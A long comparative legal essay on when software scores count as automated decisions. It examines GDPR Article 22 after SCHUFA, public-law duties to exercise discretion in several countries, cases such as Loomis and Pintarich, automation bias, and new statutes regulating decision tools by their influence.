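On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling. It applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a tool that one public body would both run and use. Although a counsellor had the formal power to decide, the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it played a determining role in the support that a jobseeker received. The Federal Administrative Court had not established whether it would play that role, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back.

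Instructions to counsellors are weak evidence on this question, because Polish counsellors could also correct the profiles and very rarely did. A court applying the SCHUFA test to the Polish profiles would probably have classed them as decisions, because they also limited which services a person could receive.

An Austrian court must predict how counsellors would use a program that the AMS had not yet introduced nationwide. The court has no override rate to go on, so it has to infer this from working conditions, such as the length of an interview, the effort of changing a result and the money attached to each group. Experience in Kentucky and Virginia suggests that the prediction could be wrong in either direction.

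### Chains of partly automated steps

Many decisions pass through several programs and several people. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and Veale examined how Article 22 applies to such chains and concluded that courts would struggle to find a clear and consistent reading. The later SCHUFA judgment resolves some of the difficulties they identified.

An early automated step can close off outcomes before any human looks at a case. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50. The other 450 applicants have lost their chance without anybody reading their applications. Although a human was involved in the recruitment as a whole, under SCHUFA the ranking can count as the decision for those 450 people, because it determined that they would go no further.

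Automation can also be selective. A benefits office might automatically pay every claim that its software rates as low risk and send the others to staff. The office's statistics would show plenty of human review, although most claimants received none. Claimants who are paid have little reason to object, but the arrangement would harm people if the software instead rejected one category automatically and referred the rest. Article 22 refers to a decision about a particular person, so whether that decision was solely automated should not depend on the organisation's average level of human involvement.

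It is harder to know when to judge how serious the effect is. When software flags a claimant for investigation, the flag may lead to nothing, or months later to the loss of a home. If only the actual outcome counts, the office cannot know when it raises the flag whether Article 22 applies. If every possible effect counts, the rule covers almost any flag, including many that an official dismisses within a minute. In SCHUFA, the court seems to have looked at what usually follows from a poor score. That test is predictable for a lender with thousands of similar cases but is little help with a new or rarely used tool.

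The SCHUFA test works least well when influence is spread over several steps. One program might estimate Mrs Dunn's income, a second compare it with the average for cleaners, a third turn the difference into a risk score, and a fourth set her file's position in Keller's queue. Perhaps none of these outputs plays a determining role alone, but together they may leave Keller with little to decide. A court could treat the chain as a single act of profiling, which seems the better reading because otherwise an organisation could avoid Article 22 by dividing one program into four. The SCHUFA judgment concerned one score from one company, and it neither requires nor excludes that reading.

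Simoncini's indirect route, in which software only supplies information, is even further from meeting the test. If Keller's screen had shown no score, it would have been hard to identify any output as the decision. The GDPR's general fairness and accuracy requirements would still have applied to the data on his screen.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch judges dealt with token human involvement eight months before SCHUFA. Drivers for the ride platforms Uber and Ola wanted to know how the companies' systems allocated rides, set prices and assessed drivers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how six Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to seek this information. In a related case, four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud.

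Uber argued that its employees made the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. It described a specialist team in which two people had to agree before a driver lost access. The Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human contribution was little more than symbolic. It found that Uber had not given enough evidence that its employees really influenced the outcome.

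The appeal court was right not to be reassured by the number of reviewers, because pairs of students in Skitka's study did no better than students working alone.

In the access cases, the appeal court also found that automatic ride allocation and pricing can significantly affect drivers because they influence their earnings. One ride is worth little, but the system makes these choices about the same driver all day. The court ordered both companies to disclose certain personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems, including Ola's fraud probability score.

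The fraud cases follow the reasoning of the 2018 guidelines, in that the judges examined what the employees did. After SCHUFA, a driver could also reach the same result by arguing that the fraud flag itself was the decision, if employees nearly always deactivated the accounts it marked. This argument is useful to a driver who cannot find out how reviewers handled the case but can show what usually follows a flag. It would not help a driver whose case reviewers handled carelessly if they clear many other flagged drivers. That driver would have to rely on the guidelines' approach.

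### Scoring in Germany after the judgment

The German government responded to SCHUFA with a bill in February 2024. It proposed a new section of the Federal Data Protection Act that would have authorised scoring under conditions, using the exception for decisions that national law permits. The bill would have barred companies from basing scores on sensitive data, a person's name or address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of a bank account. It would also have required them to tell people which kinds of data had influenced their score. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025.

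People also sued SCHUFA for damages. In spring 2025, the regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth awarded claimants 1,000 and 3,000 euros respectively for automated scoring that infringed Article 22. Other German courts dismissed similar claims, often because the claimant could not identify a particular contract that had failed because of the score.

These dismissals follow from the SCHUFA test. A person has to know who received the score and how heavily that business relied on it, and only the business has this information. OQ had a refused loan application and a national court willing to make a general finding about how banks behave. Someone who gets worse terms from a mobile phone company without explanation is in a much weaker position.

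### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

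The Act thus puts the idea behind the 2018 guidelines into legislation, and rubber-stamping a decision no longer takes it outside the rule. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement is or is not meaningful, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out what it expects of reviewers in guidance on AI and data protection written before the Act. Reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They need real influence on the outcome, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should weigh the recommendation with other factors. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Even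 a careful reviewer who usually agrees with a good tool therefore needs some record of their checks.

The British wording focuses on the person and SCHUFA on the score. In many cases they lead to the same answer, but the following examples suggest that they can lead to different ones.

| Situation | SCHUFA test in the EU | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses every applicant below a cut-off | Automated decision | Automated decision |
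| Keller confirms a suspension without opening the file, as staff nearly always do | Probably automated, because the score settles the outcome | Probably automated, because his involvement is not meaningful |
| Staff study every file but nearly always follow the score | Possibly automated, depending on how much they rely on it | Probably not automated |
| Staff often depart from the score, but one official confirms it without reading the file | Score probably not a decision, though the 2018 guidelines may still cover this case | Probably automated in that case |

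The larger difference is that EU law prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the new British rules generally allow them if organisations provide safeguards. Organisations must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Britain keeps a prohibition with exceptions mainly for significant decisions that use sensitive data, which normally require explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

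If Mrs Dunn lived in Britain and the office used no sensitive data about her, the finding that Keller's involvement was meaningless would give her the right to have somebody look at the case properly, but would not by itself make the suspension unlawful. A proper review could be enough to restore her allowance, since anyone who read her letter would see that her payday had moved. But the payments might already have stopped, and she would have to know about the right and ask. Under a prohibition, by contrast, the office must first have a legal basis for letting the software decide.

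### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the situations in which organisations may take them. It would also have made clear that a solely automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have taken it. Under the stricter 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists.

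The proposal kept the words "based solely on automated processing", so the question decided in SCHUFA would have remained. But it would have changed how easily a company could justify a decision once a court had classed it as automated. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). An online lender that employs no loan officers could say that it has no other way to decide. The Commission's supporters could reply that a customer who wants a loan within minutes gains little from a rule that makes the lender hire staff to confirm scores, and that the safeguards would still apply.

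The member states did not take up the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted in March that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22 from its draft. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, lists the remaining amendments to the GDPR, none of them to Article 22. According to the note, many delegations thought that simplification should not revise the regulation's core principles.

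The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two summaries of it, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, mention no change to Article 22. Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

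As of December 2026, the original Article 22 and the Court's reading of it therefore still apply. The Council's position makes a weaker rule less likely but does not rule one out. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and privacy parts of the package, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb.

The package's proposed limits on access requests could affect these cases more than the wording of Article 22. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's June text also contained new criteria for deciding when a request is excessive, and governments were still discussing how much an organisation would have to prove before refusing one.

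Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the Commission's amendments to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports their conclusion that workers might have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or find a lawyer to obtain information that their employer already holds. Their method shows what an employer could argue under the new text but not how a court would respond. However, the drivers in Amsterdam had used access requests to obtain information that became important to their claims, and a person who cannot find out how a company uses a score will struggle to show that the company draws strongly on it.

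## Public law: the duty to exercise one's own judgement

A minister or official who holds a discretionary power must use their own judgement in exercising it. Courts developed this rule long before computers, mainly to deal with public bodies that followed a fixed policy without considering the individual case, and with officials who did what somebody else told them. It applies to Mr Keller because the housing statute gives him discretion. If he only passed on the software's recommendation, nobody exercised the power the legislature granted.

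The rule can apply to decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. Suppose Keller had read the whole file, thought that Mrs Dunn deserved another month, and suspended her allowance because he believed he had to follow a high score. His work on the file might take the case outside Article 22, especially if his colleagues often departed from the score. In public law the suspension would still be unlawful, because he did not exercise his discretion. The rule also applies to decisions based on a paper checklist or a program that processes no personal data.

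In other respects the duty is narrower than data protection law. It binds only public bodies, so it does not help someone refused a loan by a private bank. It also applies only where an official has some room for judgement, not where statute dictates the outcome. Legislatures can override it. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. A claimant can still argue that the computer's decision was wrong, but not that a person should have made it.

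### Fettering and dictation in English law

English courts say that a public body fetters its discretion when it follows a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. The leading authority is the House of Lords' 1970 decision in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*. The ministry gave grants towards new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each. The Lords upheld the refusal, holding that a ministry with many applications to handle may adopt a precise policy as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

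By this standard, a benefits office may use a score as a starting point. Mrs Dunn's letter was something new, so the legal question is whether it could have changed the result. The override button suggests that it could, but the unread letter and the need for a team leader's approval suggest that in practice the office was not listening. British Oxygen also knew the 25-pound rule and could argue against it, whereas Mrs Dunn cannot argue against the formula behind her score because she has never seen it.

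Acting under dictation means letting somebody else take the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide its planning appeal, but his policy was to refuse permission for such land unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could consult his colleague, but he had made his colleague's view decisive. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) relies on *Lavender* to suggest that an official who follows an automated prompt without reflection may be fettering his discretion.

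The comparison works best when one body imposes a tool on another, as the Polish labour ministry did with the job centres. When an office chooses its own software, no other body is giving it orders, and the problem looks more like a rigid policy the office set for itself.

### The German and French equivalents

In German law, an authority that wrongly thinks it has no choice, or never notices that it has one, commits an error called *Ermessensausfall* (failure to exercise discretion), even if the result would have been defensible. The statutory basis is section 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, under which courts check whether an authority kept within the limits of its discretion and used it for its proper purpose. People affected by a decision can insist that the authority exercise its discretion properly. The Federal Administrative Court held in 1960 that a neighbour had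 this right against a building authority, in a case about a coal merchant's noisy band saw in a residential area.

German courts look for the error mainly in the written reasons. If a notice contains no sign of weighing, they may infer that none took place. The authority can add to its reasons during the court case, but it generally cannot weigh the circumstances for the first time at that stage. The standard sentence in Mrs Dunn's notice, that the office had considered her circumstances, would therefore be a weak defence.

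A newer provision, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, allows fully automated decisions only if a law permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. In *Case 3*, Zußner (2026) and lawyers from other countries discuss an invented case in which software sends a highly ranked teacher to a distant school and gives the post he wanted to someone ranked lower. The German contributors conclude that this breaches section 35a, because judging who suits a post requires assessment. But section 35a covers only decisions made without any human involvement. Once an official clicks "confirm", a claimant has to rely instead on an older legal error, the failure to exercise discretion.

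In French law, *incompétence négative* occurs when an authority does not use its full power because it wrongly believes that it lacks that power or that something binds it. The textbook example is the Conseil d'État's *Quéralt* judgment of 1950, about a labour minister who wrongly thought that he could not overturn a labour inspector's decision. An official who treats an advisory opinion as binding makes the same mistake, and the doctrine would easily cover officials who treat a score as an order.

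### Italy's objection to automatic rules

Italian courts had a doctrine against automatic decisions before software came into use. Simoncini recounts that the Constitutional Court repeatedly struck down statutes that forced judges to apply a fixed consequence without considering the person. The cases concerned repeat offenders, compulsory pre-trial custody and immigration policing, among other subjects.

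The closest parallel to a risk score is the presumption of dangerousness. Italian law once presumed that certain offenders found not responsible for their acts would offend again, and required their confinement. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 1972 on the ground that common experience supported the prediction. In 1982 it held that a court could not commit a mentally ill offender to a psychiatric institution without checking whether he was still dangerous. Parliament abolished such presumptions in 1986 and required an individual finding in every case.

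The Court does not reject every standard formula. In a 2014 case on compensation for injuries, it weighed its objection to automatic rules against the need to keep compulsory insurance workable for everyone. Its case law also concerns statutes that bound judges, so it would clearly count against a risk score that a judge had to follow. It does not settle what to do about a score that judges are free to ignore but rarely do.

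### The teachers and the Lazio court

After a 2015 school reform, the Italian education ministry used a private company's software to assign or transfer thousands of teachers. Some were sent to provinces far from home, although the provinces they had requested had vacancies. When a teachers' union asked to see the source code, the ministry replied that code was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it. In 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio, the TAR Lazio, rejected both arguments because the program had in effect made the decision. It added in passing that software was acceptable here only because the rules left the ministry no discretion.

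The same court went much further in rulings 9224 to 9230 of 2018. It held that an authority may not hand over a procedure, however large or complicated, to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases, particularly where the outcome affects people's legal positions. The court reasoned that an official has to gather the facts, hear those concerned, weigh the interests and give reasons, which only a human mind can do. Even perfect software could therefore only assist the official, who must remain in control of the procedure. The court based this on the constitutional guarantees of equality, judicial protection and good administration, and on the 1990 statute on administrative procedure.

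Simoncini observes that the distinction between decisions with and without discretion almost disappears in these rulings. But he reads them as a version of the non-exclusivity principle, because the court objected to software that worked alone, not to all use of software in administration. The judges therefore never had to say when an auxiliary tool stops being auxiliary.

The TAR Lazio kept to its position for a time, repeating its 2018 reasoning in a May 2019 ruling that annulled further transfers (reproduced in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi*, 2019). By then, Italy's highest administrative court had taken a different view.

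### The Consiglio di Stato's three principles

In April 2019 the Consiglio di Stato held in judgment 2270 that authorities should generally be encouraged to use software for standardised procedures with many applications and objective criteria, because it works faster than officials and excludes their negligence or favouritism. The court's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) decided the ministry's appeal against one of the 2018 rulings and extended this approach to discretionary powers. The court saw no reason in principle to confine algorithms to decisions that involve no choice, and it criticised the lower court's references to Orwell as too emotional for a subject that needs a new balance between people and machines.

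The judgment sets out three principles, drawn from European law. Under the principle of knowability, people are entitled to know that an automated process affects them and to understand its logic. The authority must be able to disclose who wrote the program, how they developed it, which data it uses and which priorities it applies. It must also explain the legal rule that the formula applies. Suppliers cannot claim confidentiality, because a company that provides its program for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires.

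The non-exclusivity principle requires a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. The principle of non-discrimination requires the authority to correct data that would lead to discriminatory results. An algorithm can satisfy the other two principles and still discriminate. Simoncini's example is COMPAS, the American risk-assessment tool. The news organisation ProPublica checked its predictions for about 10,000 defendants in a Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score corresponded to much the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

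The ministry still lost, because nobody could understand why teachers in a given position on the list had missed the posts they expected. This opacity was enough to invalidate the procedure, without proof of a mistake in any particular transfer. According to the Consiglio di Stato, the ministry had assumed that whatever the program did was lawful, when it had to prove and explain this.

The judges' definition of non-exclusivity follows Simoncini's article from the same year almost word for word, but leaves out his objection that the principle is powerless in practice. The definition also requires only that a person be able to check the result, not that they actually do so. Keller was able to check, so a lawyer defending the benefits office could say that a human capable of refuting the score was in place throughout.

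A 2022 judgment of the regional administrative court in Naples comes closer to closing this gap. According to the Italian contribution to Zußner's chapter, the court required the responsible official to check the automated result and confirm or reject it, and required the authority to continually test, update and refine the program. On this reading, Keller's click would not be enough. The Italian contributor thinks that an authority should lose if it cannot show that an official contributed to the decision, unless a law or the person's consent allowed the software to decide alone.

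Some scholars consider the Consiglio di Stato too permissive. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, argues that discretion expresses human reasonableness, which automation cannot replace. He is especially doubtful about machine learning, because an official may be unable to retrace how such a program reached its result. But an official who cannot retrace the result cannot really refute it either, so the court's own principles would exclude the program.

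### Judgement built into the software

The Consiglio di Stato's approach implies that an authority can exercise some of its judgement in advance, when it decides what the software should do. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls this the anticipation of discretion. On that account, Italian law now provides for judgement at two points, first when the authority sets the criteria and their weights, and again when an official reviews the individual result.

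There is a good argument that the earlier choice is a genuine exercise of power. The 25-pound limit in British Oxygen was also a choice that the ministry made in advance, and it treated all applicants alike. In 2018 the French Constitutional Council allowed algorithms to serve as the only basis for certain administrative decisions, subject to safeguards, but excluded programs that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. This makes sense if the authority exercises its judgement by choosing the rules, because it has not chosen rules it does not know.

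The weakness of the argument is that the people who set the weights may not be the people the law empowered to decide. Ferrari Zumbini imagines a city that asks a company to optimise its bus routes. Somebody must choose whether the program should shorten the average journey, cut costs or serve more streets. If the city does not choose, a technician will, perhaps without noticing. An Estonian court faced a similar issue in 2023, in a case about software that placed pupils in schools. According to the Estonian contribution to Zußner's chapter, the court held the public authority responsible for the parameters. The program appeared to have served the schools' interest in an even distribution of pupils instead of the children's interests. An authority that gives its software the wrong task has to correct the results.

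Well-chosen weights cannot account for circumstances that nobody foresaw. If the designers of the benefits software never thought about employers moving a payday, they exercised no judgement about Mrs Dunn's situation, and only Keller could have done so. This seems to be the best reason for requiring judgement both in designing the software and in deciding each case where a statute calls for individual consideration.

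### Law 132 of 2025

Italy's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, in force since 10 October 2025, turned much of this case law into legislation. Manganaro, who writes on administrative law, says the law resulted from a long parliamentary debate and the administrative courts' work on the subject.

Article 14 directs public authorities to use AI to work faster and improve their services, and to make its operation understandable and its use traceable. AI may only support a decision; the official keeps the power to decide and, in the translation given by Ferrari Zumbini, "remains solely responsible for any measures and procedures involving artificial intelligence". Article 15 is stricter for the courts and reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. Campo and Gaston (2026), writing about the offices that assist Italian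 judges, place critical evaluation among the tasks that cannot be automated.

Ferrari Zumbini reads Article 14 to mean that officials must check a computer's output against the law and the circumstances of the case rather than passively accept it. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the statute mainly allocates authority and responsibility, and Keller already has both. Making him solely responsible could encourage him to check more carefully, but it could also make him more likely to follow the office's tool if, like the Polish counsellors, he fears being blamed for overriding it.

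The law also refers to artificial intelligence, but the software that placed the teachers may have been an ordinary program following fixed rules. For such programs, the case law of the Consiglio di Stato remains the main protection.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a COMPAS assessment rating Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment when explaining the sentence of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

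Loomis asked to see how COMPAS had produced its rating, but the company treated the method as a trade secret. He argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the rating's accuracy and because the rating rested on data about groups instead of an assessment of him as an individual.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set conditions for using COMPAS scores in future cases. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must state other factors that independently support the sentence.

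Any report that contains a COMPAS score must include written warnings to the judge that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend, and that no one had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings must also state that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

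The conditions leave an awkward distinction between considering a score and relying on it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may do the first but not the second. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The federal government advised against it, conceding that such tools could raise constitutional questions but arguing that the score had not been the only reason for his sentence. The Court declined in 2017.

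### Whether "not the only factor" is a workable standard

Simoncini objects that a decision-maker can always claim to have merely consulted the tool. This objection applies directly to *Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence because the score was only one factor among several.

Defenders of *Loomis* can reply that a judge must do more than assert that he reached his own decision. He must name independent factors, and an appeal court can check whether the record supports them and whether they justify the sentence. The trial judge in *Loomis* later explained that he had used the score to corroborate conclusions he had reached on other grounds, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The record contained other grounds, including the circumstances of the shooting. An official who could offer only a score and boilerplate wording would fail this test.

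But a review of reasons that finds an outcome justified without the score cannot rule out that the score influenced it. In Virginia, sex offenders just above a cut-off score received much longer sentences than those just below it. An appeal court reading those sentences one by one would probably have found each well supported, because the judge could cite the offence, so only a comparison of the two groups reveals the score's influence.

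That influence was not necessarily improper, since Virginia's guidelines invited judges to consider the score. The non-exclusivity principle allows a tool to influence a decision, but it does not distinguish a judge who gives the score some weight from one who would have followed it whatever the file contained.

The word "determinative" comes closer to that line, because applying it means asking what the judge would have done without the score. Even a judge who tries to answer honestly may be unable to. Some pilots in the automation-bias experiments remembered warning signs that had never appeared, and a judge who has read "high risk" may likewise come to think that the rest of the file supports that rating.

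Simoncini's own proposal, that decision-makers should justify their agreement with the output, would give a reviewing court more to examine. Keller could easily write that Mrs Dunn's wages looked irregular. But if he had to explain why the software's inference from those wages was sound in her case, he would have to address the obvious alternative explanation in her letter.

Review is also stronger when the reviewer decides the case again. An Austrian administrative court that hears an appeal against an automated decision must establish the facts and give its own reasons, and it may not simply adopt the algorithm's result. In the Netherlands, a person who objects to a decision is entitled to have the authority reconsider it completely, and Zußner's Dutch co-authors assume that only people can do this. A claimant in those systems does not have to prove what influenced the first official. But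 the new reviewer may still see the old score and could defer to it too.

### Pintarich and the mental element of a decision

An Australian case raised a more basic question, whether a decision exists at all if no person has made up their mind. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014 he received a letter stating that he could settle the debt by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, by the end of January. He borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office then demanded more interest. An officer had entered information into a computer that generated the letter from a template, and had not read the letter before it went out.

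In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had not concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision to waive it, whatever the letter said. Justice Kerr dissented, objecting that complex decisions made without human mental processes were rapidly becoming normal. In his view, the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to this change, and an agency should not be able to disown a letter that it would expect the recipient to act on.

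The majority's test protects officials from being held to something they never meant, and the letter in this case was probably a mistake. But the test would have the odd effect of making captured decisions harder to challenge the more completely the software had taken over. If Keller's click involved no real thought, one could argue that nobody had decided to suspend Mrs Dunn's allowance. Her money would have stopped, but she would then have no decision to challenge under a law that lets courts review only "decisions".

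It makes more sense to treat the missing judgement as a defect in the decision. The TAR Lazio came close to the Australian majority's view when it wrote that the transfers involved no true administrative activity, but it annulled them for that reason instead of concluding that there was nothing to review. In SCHUFA, the court likewise protected people by interpreting "decision" broadly. Courts could still apply a mental test to letters that officials send by mistake, as long as authorities that act on automated results cannot use it to avoid review.

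### Automation bias as a legal error

Several existing grounds of review could cover the effects of automation bias, although it is not an established ground itself. The table below lists the grounds that Kazim and Tomlinson identify in English law. The last column applies them to Mrs Dunn's case, assuming that English law governed it.

| Ground of review | How automation bias can lead to it | Mrs Dunn's case |
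|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a relevant consideration | The official follows the output and leaves out something the law requires him to weigh | Keller did not consider her letter about the payday |
| Using an irrelevant consideration, or a mistake of fact | The official uses an output for a purpose that it does not suit, or accepts a false fact | He treated a sign of irregular data as evidence of hidden income |
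| Fettering of discretion | The official follows the output without reflection | He confirmed because the screen recommended it |
| Failure to make reasonable inquiries | The official relies on the output and does not find out enough about the case | The letter was two clicks away |

The first and last grounds are the most promising for her, because neither requires her to prove anything about Keller's psychology. Kazim and Tomlinson make the same point more generally, noting that a court can quash a decision if the official overlooked something important, without asking whether a machine caused the oversight. However, English courts usually let the authority decide how much investigation a case needs, and intervene only if its choice was unreasonable. An office with thousands of files could argue that it cannot be expected to read every letter, although that argument is weak where the statute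 requires it to consider each claimant's circumstances.

Cases are harder when the claimant cannot point to an overlooked document. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a system that sorts applications by risk, where everyone in the high-risk group is refused. A court would then have to examine whether officials had become too dependent on the risk ratings. Such dependence usually develops gradually and would show up mainly in data about many decisions, which the authority may not have collected or published.

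A court could avoid some of this by looking at the office's arrangements instead of the individual official. Under English law, a judge's decision can be challenged if a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias, without proof that a personal interest influenced the case. By analogy, a court might ask whether an office's time limits and approval rules create a real possibility that officials do not exercise their judgement. This would considerably extend the existing rule, which concerns partiality, because Keller's problem was lack of time. *British Oxygen* may offer a more direct route to the same result. It makes a policy unlawful if the authority has in practice closed its mind to exceptions, and working conditions are good evidence of that.

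English courts had not applied these grounds to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023. Ferrari Zumbini, writing in 2026, still says only that British courts may find that an over-rigid algorithmic policy fetters discretion. The important rulings of 2025, including the Court of Justice's ruling on the duty to explain automated decisions, mostly concerned what people can find out about a system. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a state-backed discount on electricity bills.

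These rulings help a claimant show that a program applied the wrong rule, but they offer little guidance on officials who accepted a wrong result. The 2025 order in *Velesaca v. Decker* addressed how officials used their discretion, and relied on statistics rather than evidence of what any officer had thought. However, that case concerned an agency's policy more than its software.

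## Statutes that regulate tools by their influence on a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to exercise discretion concern individual decisions, and usually matter only once somebody has complained. Newer laws impose duties concerning the tool, such as testing it for bias, telling people about it or training the staff who use it. Since nearly every office uses software, each legislature has had to choose how much a tool must influence a decision before these duties apply. The table gives the wording of six rules and their status in early December 2026.

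| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" | Impact assessment, notice, explanation | In force for federal departments |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A listed tool can escape the duties by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | Risk management, records, human oversight | Act in force, but these duties start in December 2027 |
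| New York City, Local Law 144 | Tool used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Yearly bias audit, notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, privacy regulations | Technology used "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Notice, access, opt-out or human appeal | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Output that is "a non-de minimis factor" in a decision and "affects the outcome" | Notice, explanation, human review on request | Starts on 1 January 2027, but a court order delays enforcement |
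| Australia, Privacy Act | Program that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related to making" one | Disclosure in the privacy policy | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

Canada's directive has the lowest threshold, covering any tool that helps an official decide, including one like Mr Keller's. The definition can be this broad because the duties depend on the stakes. A department answers a questionnaire about the system and the decision, which places the system at one of four impact levels. A computer may decide alone at the lowest two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the highest two. The directive is an internal rule of the federal government, so it does not bind provinces or companies.

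Australia's duty covers more organisations but requires much less of them. Government agencies and the companies subject to the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions programs make alone, and which kinds programs contribute to substantially and directly. The duty covers only decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Mrs Dunn would learn from such a policy that the office uses software when it suspends benefits, but not that the software had given her a score of 87.

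California has the highest threshold of the six. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making only if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An earlier draft of the regulations also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency removed those words in 2025.

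Keller would probably fail California's test because he never analysed the letter. But only the business knows what its reviewers analysed, and if it believes they meet the test, it has no reason to disclose the tool. The regulations also cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and they don't cover decisions about public benefits.

### Colorado's attempts to define influence

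In May 2026 Colorado replaced a 2024 law on high-risk AI that had never taken effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies to tools whose output is more than a minor factor in such a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, and tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review.

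Unlike California's regulations, the Act has no general exception for tools whose output a person reviews. The law firm briefing *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) argues that the output will count in most situations, because an organisation would otherwise have no reason to use the tool.

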